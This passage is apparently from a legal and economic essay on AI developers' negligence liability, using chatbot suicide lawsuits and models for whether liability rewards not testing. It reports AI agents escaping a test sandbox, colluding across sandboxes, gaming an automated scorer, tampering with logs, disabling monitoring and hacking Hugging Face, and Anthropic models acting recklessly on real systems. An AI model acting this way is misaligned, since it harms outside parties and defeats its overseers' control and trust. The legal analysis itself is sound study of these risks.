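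Scale matters under the Hand formula. If a small company's agent had the same fault but handled 2 million tasks a month instead of 100 million, the expected harm would be $120,000 a year. A $200,000 forecast would not be worth its cost, even if the fault were certain. The company might still have to run cheap public tests, and it would have to reconsider the forecast as its business grew. This argument would be much weaker for a small company whose model could cause very serious harm.

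Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. They often can't see how people use a model, and other people may fine-tune it in ways that change its behavior. A forecast based on the original model might not predict an altered copy's behavior well. It would be unfair to blame the developer for failing to replay private conversations it couldn't access. But the developer also can't monitor or withdraw every copy, so it has reason to test more carefully before release, including for failures that fine-tuning is known to cause.

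Courts can allow for these differences without exempting small or open-weight developers from negligence law. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts ask whether a standard applies to the particular defendant and risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. A plaintiff suing a small developer would do better to point to a public test the developer could have run than to a forecast that depended on another company's data.

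## How are developers' own tests used in lawsuits?

Plaintiffs' lawyers cite a developer's tests to argue that the company knew about a danger or tested too hastily, while the company cites the same tests to argue that it took care. Courts have examined little of this evidence so far. Most of it appears in complaints and answers, the documents in which each side sets out what it hopes to prove.

### Hasty testing and a passed scorecard

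Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI in August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT formed an emotional bond with Adam and drew him away from people who could have helped him. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week so that it could release GPT-4o before Google released a competing product.

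Other plaintiffs have made the same allegation about the testing. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

If a jury believed this, it could conclude that OpenAI had rushed. But the plaintiffs would still have to show what a few more months of testing would have found. Their best candidate may be a problem that OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued, which is that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. OpenAI said this more than a year after GPT-4o's release, so the family would need to prove that a reasonable developer could have discovered the problem in 2024. They could argue that a developer could have tested for it without new science, by having the model talk for hours with a simulated user in distress.

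OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, pleading that GPT-4o had gone through "state-of-the-art testing" and passed the company's scorecard. It also blamed Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI was calling the user's behavior unforeseeable, not the model's, so this isn't quite the unpredictability defense.

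"State of the art" could mean any of the three things that the tugs of 1928 illustrated. If OpenAI tested GPT-4o about as thoroughly as its competitors tested their models, it met the industry's custom, but that is not conclusive under Hand's rule. Passing scores help a developer's defense only if the tests covered the danger that caused the injury. OpenAI's 2024 scorecard for GPT-4o covered cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Good scores in those areas are weak evidence of how the model would treat a suicidal teenager. OpenAI would do better to rely on any tests it ran of conversations about self-harm.

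The family's most specific evidence comes from OpenAI's own monitoring. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI could reply that no employee read the flags, but a company that builds software to detect suicidal users would have difficulty arguing that it had no reason to check the results.

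### What the *Garcia* ruling decided

The most important ruling on foreseeability so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including negligence. Under Florida law, a company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk, and Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test. She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design.

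Garcia also sued Google, because it had supported Character Technologies and had once employed the company's founders. She alleged that Google's internal research had found the underlying technology too dangerous to release. Conway let her pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The research that allegedly led Google to hold back its own chatbot thus became evidence that Google knew Character Technologies' chatbot was dangerous.

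A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore decided only that a jury could find the harm foreseeable. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury weighed the evidence.

A later ruling was more limited. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) tracks a federal lawsuit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because of ChatGPT. In April 2026 the judge ruled that the case could continue alongside a state lawsuit by the mother's estate, but did not decide whether OpenAI had tested its model properly.

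### Florida's allegation of ignored warnings

State attorneys general have also sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and addicted children. According to the Attorney General's announcement, OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

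The value of such warnings depends on how specific they were. Lines's lawyers quote one from OpenAI's safety researchers, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A jury might conclude from this that the company had the wrong priorities, but the warning doesn't identify a danger to a particular kind of user or a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. A memo reporting that GPT-4o had encouraged a suicidal tester would be far more damaging.

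Florida also contrasts OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's measured performance. It says the advertisements recommended ChatGPT for everything from farming to health care without disclosing that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45 percent of answers about world events.

In a deception case, the state can use test results without proving that any particular injury was foreseeable. It has to show that the company told the public something misleading. An honest system card might help OpenAI rebut the charge, but few people who see an advertisement will have read the card. The card could also hurt OpenAI if it showed that the company knew about mistakes its advertisements didn't mention.

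### The Hugging Face intrusion

The lawsuits over chatbots concern models that customers were using. California's case is about models that OpenAI was still testing.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be isolated (City & State PA, 2026). The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

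OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' records, and the testing organization METR published the results in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what led up to the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on all of them. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how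 the exercises were scored, rather than to steal the answers. They also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had been given an impossible task.

The agents' apparent motive could affect how a court describes the harm. Developers already knew that models sometimes exploit mistakes in automated scoring, so a plaintiff could describe the attack as another case of cheating on a test, by agents that happened to have strong hacking skills and a way out of the test environment. OpenAI could answer that earlier cheating had stayed inside the test, and that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organize an attack on another company.

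The report is much better evidence than an allegation, but no court has tested it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators could not question the unreleased model, which accounted for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. If OpenAI has kept the model, a court might order the company to let an expert repeat the exercises, which would help show whether a trial run with fewer agents would have revealed the danger.

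### "Entirely foreseeable"

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state gives several reasons why OpenAI should have expected it:

- OpenAI's models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks by themselves.
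- OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task.
- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during its experiments that it uses in its public models.
- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

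The second reason is that California uses the unpredictability defense against OpenAI, arguing that the company should have expected trouble because its models are unpredictable. A company may be unable to predict which computer its agents will attack, or when, and still know that agents with these skills and tendencies need a stronger sandbox.

But knowing that models are unpredictable does not show whether the sandbox was adequate, since every developer of large models has the same problem. The signs from the weeks before the attack would be much stronger evidence, because they concern the same agents, sandbox and kind of failure. *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, reports the state's allegation that researchers had already seen unauthorized internet access and communication between agents that should have been isolated. A developer that knew this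 could hardly claim that its sandbox was secure.

California does not say in these passages whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Ignoring them would require actual knowledge, which could support a finding of recklessness. If OpenAI missed them, that would suggest constructive knowledge at most, and the state would have to show that competent monitoring would have caught them. OpenAI says it learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That account helps OpenAI deny that it knew, but also supports California's claim that the monitoring was poor.

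Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A company's failure to follow its own policy can be evidence of negligence, but California can use it more directly by arguing that OpenAI misled the public about what it was doing.

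### What OpenAI knew in July

Some of California's evidence dates from after the attack. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only incidents before the attack could have warned OpenAI about it. The complaint's introduction does not give the number of those earlier incidents or the total number of test runs. If there were 10,000 runs, OpenAI lost control about once in every 125, but if there were 100 million, it did so about once in every 1.25 million.

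Boone describes two other disclosures that Bonta relies on. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports are relevant to whether a judge should order OpenAI to change its practices now, and they would count against OpenAI if similar agents escaped next year, but neither can prove what OpenAI knew in July.

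### Why California did not plead negligence

California alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

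These claims suit an attorney general, who is not the injured party. Hugging Face itself could have trouble suing for negligence. Its security staff reportedly spent two weeks dealing with the attack, and courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

California may still have to prove that OpenAI knew about the hazard. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had actually known about the hazard when they promoted the paint, although the judge could infer this from circumstantial evidence. If the court applied that rule to OpenAI, showing that the company had missed warning signs would not be enough for the nuisance claim. The state would need internal messages or test records showing that somebody had noticed them.

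The case could also affect later negligence suits. If the court found that the attack was foreseeable, and its judgment depended on that finding, another injured company might ask a judge to treat the finding as binding on OpenAI without retrying the issue. A settlement would normally produce no such finding.

The state has struggled to get OpenAI's records. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta calls this obstruction. A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to demand documents, and the unpublished test results may matter more than anything OpenAI has disclosed.

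### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented when announcing it in July. That may be true and still be a weak defense, because a careful expert would anticipate some accidents that have never happened before.

After California sued OpenAI, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

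The comparison with other laboratories could help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care. If every competent developer has this problem, perhaps nobody yet knows how to prevent it, and a jury might hesitate to call one company careless. But if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the attack.

AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, may also limit what OpenAI can argue. It may not apply here, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the plaintiff is the state. The case is less than a month old, and the court has not decided whether any of the allegations are true.

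### Anthropic's incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

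A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would have to prove that the people who ran the tests had been reckless. Anthropic used the word "recklessly" to describe its models, though a lawyer might still quote it to a jury.

The companies' disclosures point to different precautions. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox and cooperated across sandboxes, so a developer that has read about them should test its sandbox against agents working together. Anthropic's models already had an open connection and did not have to escape, so a developer that knows this should check that the test environment is offline before a test starts. Telling the model that it is in a simulation is not a substitute for that check.

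If the same misconfiguration caused damage at another company in 2027, a plaintiff could cite Anthropic's report as evidence that the company had notice of almost exactly that hazard. The check would be a small burden, so the Hand formula would strongly favor requiring it. Anthropic would be in an even weaker position if it repeated the mistake.

Improvements that a company makes after an incident have a similar effect. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use them to prove that the company was negligent beforehand. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. A victim of the earlier break-ins ordinarily couldn't cite the suspension as proof of negligence, but someone injured in 2027 could cite it to show that the precaution was workable.

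Plaintiffs are already using one company's incidents against others. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the OpenAI intrusion, then cites incidents in which Anthropic's models made a false report to the Philadelphia police and accessed Georgia's vote counts from behind a paywall. Even without the lawsuit, other developers would have had reason to know of the problem. By late July, according to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

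Under the approach in *Borel*, a manufacturer is expected to keep up with such reports. Google could not plausibly claim it had never heard of an agent escaping from a test. But OpenAI's weak sandbox does not prove that Google's is weak, so a plaintiff suing Google for negligence would still need evidence about Google.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies' models are "black boxes" and that the companies know of no reliable way to control them. This argument is risky for a person suing for negligence, because the companies could reply that no reasonable precaution existed. It is less risky for the nonprofits, who are asking the court for an injunction rather than compensation.

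### A general warning or notice of this harm?

Most system cards contain general warnings about what a model might do. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August 2024, the month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI said that users might form social relationships with the model and that the subject needed further study. Early testers had used language suggesting an emotional bond.

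His parents could cite the card to show that OpenAI had anticipated emotional attachment, which they say contributed to his death. OpenAI could reply that attachment is usually harmless and that the card did not mention suicide. A court that describes harms broadly would probably find that the warning made the general danger foreseeable but did not prove breach.

OpenAI later published more specific figures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which came out that October, it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was:

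0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The post also reported a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases, and ordinary conversations might go better. A plaintiff's lawyer might still multiply the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million and tell the jury, misleadingly, that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people every week. Even without that calculation, no developer with these figures could call a conversation with a suicidal user unexpected. OpenAI, however, could cite the improvement as evidence of care.

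Adam had died six months earlier, so the figures are not evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. They are more relevant to claims by people injured after October 2025.

In another case, a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in April 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026), filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about him, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. The police later arrested him, and he faced four felony charges. If Doe proves her claim about the notice, nobody will need to argue about how broadly to describe the danger, because OpenAI would have known who was threatening whom.

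The table arranges these examples from the most general knowledge to the most specific. The last two rest on allegations.

| What the developer knew | Example | What it would help a plaintiff prove |
|---|---|---|
| A general danger | The remarks about emotional attachment in GPT-4o's system card | Harm of this general kind was foreseeable |
| How common the danger was | OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent | The risk was large enough to justify more precautions |
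| A failure in this particular system | Signs that OpenAI's agents had already left their sandbox | A particular precaution was overdue |
| A threat to a particular person | Doe's notice about her stalker | The company consciously disregarded a known danger |

### Who can use a system card in court?

Rules of evidence tend to favor the plaintiff when a developer's tests are used in a lawsuit. A party can usually introduce its opponent's statements, so a plaintiff can show the jury the relevant page of a system card. If the developer offers the same card to prove that its model passed a test, the plaintiff can object that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court. The developer would usually need a witness who could explain how it ran the test. The plaintiff's lawyer could then ask that witness how long the testing took, what it left out and whether the model detected that it was being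 tested.

Both sides of a dispute can rely on the same system card, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk and then released it without the extra safeguards its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. It said the model had completed the full testing process described in the system card and had not shown that ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

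If someone were injured, a jury might have to decide whether OpenAI's tests for autonomy were good enough to justify leaving out the safeguards. The high risk rating would help the plaintiff prove that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI's defense would then depend on the quality of a second test, which found no long-range autonomy.

A developer might replace the specific results in its system cards with a long list of everything that could go wrong, to make the cards less useful to plaintiffs. The cards would then lose their value as evidence of care, but they would still show that the developer had thought of each danger. Users also could not tell from the list which dangers were likely. Reporting a measured failure rate and the safeguard chosen because of it would give plaintiffs more to quote, but the developer would have a reasoned decision to defend.

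## Does liability reward a developer for not looking?

Suppose a developer suspects that its agent has a dangerous fault, and a $200,000 test would show whether it does. If the test finds the fault, the developer has to pay for a safeguard, and a jury may later see the result. If the developer never runs the test, it can say that it did not know about the fault. Scholars have warned for decades that liability can make ignorance the cheaper choice. Whether it does depends largely on how likely a court is to decide that the developer should have looked.

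### Which rules make ignorance pay?

The economist Steven Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed a company that does not know how dangerous its activity is but can find out before deciding how much care to take. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, use a similar model, in which the total cost of an activity is

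x + p(x) × d

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and d is the damage an accident does. A company that doesn't know whether d is large or small has to choose the x that suits the average. If it finds out, it can spend more when the activity is dangerous and less when it is safe. Information therefore lowers the total cost on average, and society benefits as long as the information costs less than it saves. The company may not benefit, though, because under some liability rules it doesn't bear the whole cost of accidents.

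The hypothetical agent shows how much the rule matters. With the fault, the agent causes $6 million of harm a year, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent 80 percent of it. Suppose a reasonable developer would estimate a 10 percent chance of the fault. Installing the safeguard without a test would not be worthwhile, because it would prevent only $480,000 of harm on average. The test would be worthwhile, because it costs $200,000 and gives a 10 percent chance of a $3.8 million net saving, which is worth $380,000. The table shows what the developer itself would expect to pay in a year under each rule if courts applied it perfectly.

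| Liability rule | Cost of staying ignorant | Cost of testing and fixing any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $600,000 | $420,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer actually knew | $0 | $300,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $600,000 | $300,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it runs the test. If courts considered only what the developer actually knew, it would skip the test and owe nothing, because without the result it would have no duty to install the safeguard. Even a free test would leave it $100,000 worse off on average, since a bad result would oblige it to buy the safeguard. If courts also considered what the developer should have known, they would hold it liable for skipping a worthwhile test, and running the test would again be cheaper than skipping it.

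These results match Shavell's, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize them. Strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in another 1992 paper that negligence can lead companies to spend too much on information. A company that learns exactly what the standard of care requires can meet it and escape liability for the remaining harm.

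American negligence law uses constructive knowledge, so in principle it falls in the table's last row. But a plaintiff has to prove what the developer should have known, and may fail. The more often plaintiffs fail, the closer the law comes to the middle row in practice.

### Toxic chemicals

The best-known argument that liability rewards ignorance in practice concerns chemicals. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner found that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce, and she partly blamed tort law.

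Someone who sues a manufacturer after developing cancer has to present scientific research showing that its product can cause cancer. Usually the manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If it does none, victims can rarely prove their case, and the manufacturer gets what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does the research and finds a danger, it has produced the evidence victims lacked, which Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge". Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing met the state of the art, but others do not, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short loses this defense, and its own results may then count against it.

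Wagner criticizes manufacturers for leaving gaps in knowledge that ordinary tests could fill. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required two basic screening tests for several chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical, the manufacturer Monsanto objected. Wagner does not expect manufacturers to resolve every doubt. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals would require exposing 3 million animals and comparing them with 3 million others.

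She also compared safety research with commercial research on 43 little-studied chemicals. Patent mentions of a chemical typically outnumbered studies of its toxicity by between ten and a thousand to one. Commercial interest in a chemical had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies. Researchers at universities or research institutes wrote 95 percent of the 195 studies in humans, although manufacturers may have paid for some of them.

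These figures show that companies invested in chemicals without publishing much about their safety, but they are weaker evidence that liability was the reason. Wagner selected the 43 from chemicals on which the EPA had little information, so they don't represent chemicals in general. She acknowledges that neither consumers nor regulators gave manufacturers much reason to test, and that some manufacturers may have kept their results private. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) also note that firms will not want to reveal unfavorable information about their products. An outsider who finds no published tests therefore can't tell whether a company chose not to test or withheld its results.

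Pressures other than liability can make companies publish safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. The next year, the chemical industry agreed with the EPA to provide basic data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals, though tort law had not changed.

Ignorance protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company. Wagner says her argument may not hold for injuries that appear immediately, because victims can prove the cause more easily. If the hypothetical agent wrecks a machine, its records will probably show which command did the damage, and nobody needs a study to establish that agents can wreck machines. But if a person becomes depressed during months of conversations with a chatbot, their family's position is closer to a cancer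 patient's. Depression has many causes, and the developer holds most of the data that could show whether its chatbot makes depression more likely.

### What a written record can cost

Compensation normally depends on how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Punitive damages depend on what the defendant knew and did about it, so a test result can increase what a developer owes. In California, they require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company that consciously disregards a danger to other people can meet that description, but only if somebody senior enough took part in the decision or approved it.

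The Ford Pinto case shows how a company's own tests can become evidence against it. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at fairly low speed. Ford sold the car without inexpensive changes that would have made the tank safer. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after a collision, killing the driver and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger. The jury awarded the passenger about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld the reduced award, relying partly on evidence that Ford's managers knew the test results and went ahead anyway.

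Ford would have had a better defense against punitive damages if it had never crash-tested the Pinto, or if it had tested the car and then fixed the fuel tank. The court was punishing Ford for leaving the tank unfixed after the tests, but a cautious lawyer might still conclude that it is legally safer not to test.

According to Ramakrishnan, a record of testing gives plaintiffs' lawyers more to attack. It may help them prove both that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Juries that think badly of a company may also award more for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan cites Margaret Berger, a law professor who explained in 1997 why a corporation might rationally conclude that it was not in its "best interest to test and disclose".

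### Would the hypothetical developer test?

If the chance of the fault is 50 percent, as in the earlier calculation of what a test is worth, a careful developer would install the safeguard even without a test. But the 50 percent figure is the developer's own estimate, and a plaintiff might be unable to prove that a reasonable developer would have shared it.

Let q be the chance that a court would find that the developer should have known of the fault and make it pay for the harm. If the developer neither tests nor installs the safeguard, its expected cost is:

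50% × $6 million × q = $3 million × q

If it tests and finds the fault, it installs the safeguard, which leaves $1.2 million of harm a year. In theory a careful developer owes nothing for that harm. In practice a jury might decide, perhaps with hindsight, that it should have done still more. Suppose it has an even chance of having to pay:

$200,000 + 50% × ($1 million + 50% × $1.2 million) = $1 million

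Testing therefore costs less than not testing if q is above about 33 percent. If courts never made a careful developer pay for the remaining harm, testing would cost $700,000 and the threshold would fall to about 23 percent.

Now suppose that the written record triples the damages, because the jury learns that the developer knew about the fault and thinks the safeguard was inadequate. The $1.2 million becomes $3.6 million:

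$200,000 + 50% × ($1 million + 50% × $3.6 million) = $1.6 million

If a developer expects the record to triple damages, it is better off testing only if q is above about 53 percent. A developer that thought a court had a 40 percent chance of ruling against it would therefore not test, although it would if it expected ordinary damages.

The developer also has a third choice, which is to install the safeguard without testing. If it again has an even chance of paying for any remaining harm, this costs:

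$1 million + 50% × 50% × $1.2 million = $1.3 million

Taking precautions without testing costs more than testing does with ordinary damages, but less than testing does if the test record triples the damages. Fear of the record could therefore lead a developer to skip the test and take precautions anyway. People would be as safe as if it had tested, but half the time the developer would pay for a safeguard it didn't need, and it would learn nothing it could use in its next agent.

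Finding the fault and doing nothing is by far the developer's worst choice, with an expected cost of $9.2 million if it had to pay triple damages for all the harm. A company is unlikely to order a test if its executives already know they won't delay the release whatever the result.

### How better prediction changes the calculation

A reliable test raises q, especially once a competitor has adopted it or an expert can rerun it on a stored copy of the model. If q rises from 20 to 60 percent, the expected cost of ignorance rises from $600,000 to $1.8 million. Testing would then cost less than ignorance even with tripled damages, although the blind safeguard would still cost less than either.

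Better methods may also make the record less dangerous, because a jury might be less inclined to blame a developer that can show it measured the remaining risk accurately. If the chance of paying for the remaining harm fell from 50 to 25 percent, then with tripled damages the cost of testing would fall from $1.6 million to $1.15 million, less than the $1.3 million cost of the blind safeguard. If the chance also fell to 25 percent for the blind safeguard, the two choices would cost the same.

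This change in incentives depends on somebody developing the test. Until then, q is close to zero for a failure that nobody has imagined. A developer that discovers the failure and publishes a way to detect it raises q for itself and every competitor. Liability therefore does least to encourage exploratory research, such as the survey questions and odd experiments that uncovered emergent misalignment. A nonprofit that was not selling a model did that work. Once it was public, commercial developers had much more reason to check their own models.

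### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

In Shavell's model, a strictly liable company has no reason to avoid learning about the harm it causes, because it has to pay for all of it anyway. Ramakrishnan doubts, for two reasons, that making AI developers strictly liable would solve the problem.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but juries can still consider fault when they set damages. Evidence that a company knew about a danger would expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would have a serious downside, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

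Under strict liability, a plaintiff must still prove that the product caused the harm, and the company has even more to lose from evidence that it did, because it must then pay even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep logs of what users do. If it publishes the weights and a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model the criminal used. The need to prove causation therefore favors publishing the weights, the riskier form of release, under both strict liability and negligence. But negligence also makes the developer consider whether a jury might call that release careless, which strict liability does not.

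Wagner made a similar objection to Shavell's own conclusion, which she argues assumes that plaintiffs can get the information they need from somewhere other than the company. When nobody has studied a chemical, they can't, so its manufacturer escapes strict liability as well. The objection is strong for slow or diffuse harms, but weaker when an AI agent deletes a customer's files and leaves a clear record of doing so.

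Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when companies can buy insurance, they may be worse off for learning about their own risk, under strict liability as well as negligence. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy insurance at an average price. If it investigates, it may find that its risk is high and have to pay more, or that its risk is low and pay less. A company that dislikes uncertainty may therefore prefer not to investigate. Insured companies still have a reason to be careful, since insurers can raise premiums after a claim. In California, companies also can't insure against punitive damages, so they have to pay the damages that depend most on what they knew.

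Negligence also has the advantage of bringing out information, because plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness have a reason to demand internal messages, test results and records of who approved a release. According to Ramakrishnan, plaintiffs' investigations have probably helped expose dangerous products and prompt regulators to act. If victims could win without proving fault, they would have less reason to investigate, though the prospect of punitive damages would still give them some.

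### Is the problem worse for AI?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can reward AI developers for not looking. Regulators can order carmakers and chemical companies to test their products or report dangers, which partly offsets the temptation to stay ignorant. AI developers have no comparable regulator in the United States. The state laws that require safety protocols for the most advanced models deal mainly with very large-scale harm, so they put less pressure on a developer to check whether its agent occasionally wrecks a machine.

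Society also depends unusually heavily on the companies to discover the risks, because they employ much of the leading technical talent and control the newest models. A university can buy a chemical and feed it to mice, but it needs the company's permission to study the weights of an unreleased model. Some of the most serious dangers, such as models evading human control, are still poorly understood, so the missing research is often exploratory, which is the kind liability encourages least.

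The problem may be less severe for AI. A solvent can work well and still cause cancer 20 years later, so its manufacturer may lose no sales by ignoring the danger. But an AI agent that deletes files or invents test results is already a bad product, so its developer has to find such failures to sell it. Developers have much less commercial reason to look for rare failures, injuries to people who are not customers, and harmful behavior that users enjoy. A company that earns money from long conversations might not want to know how many of its users are becoming emotionally dependent.

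Ramakrishnan cautions against assuming that AI companies care only about their own interests, but thinks it equally unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Companies that preferred not to know

The tobacco industry provides some of the clearest evidence that fear of lawsuits can stop research. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company prevented him from publishing the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. Ten years later he told Congress that the company had thought the results would hurt it in litigation. The company had already looked, and it stopped when it saw the results. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities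 are harmful.

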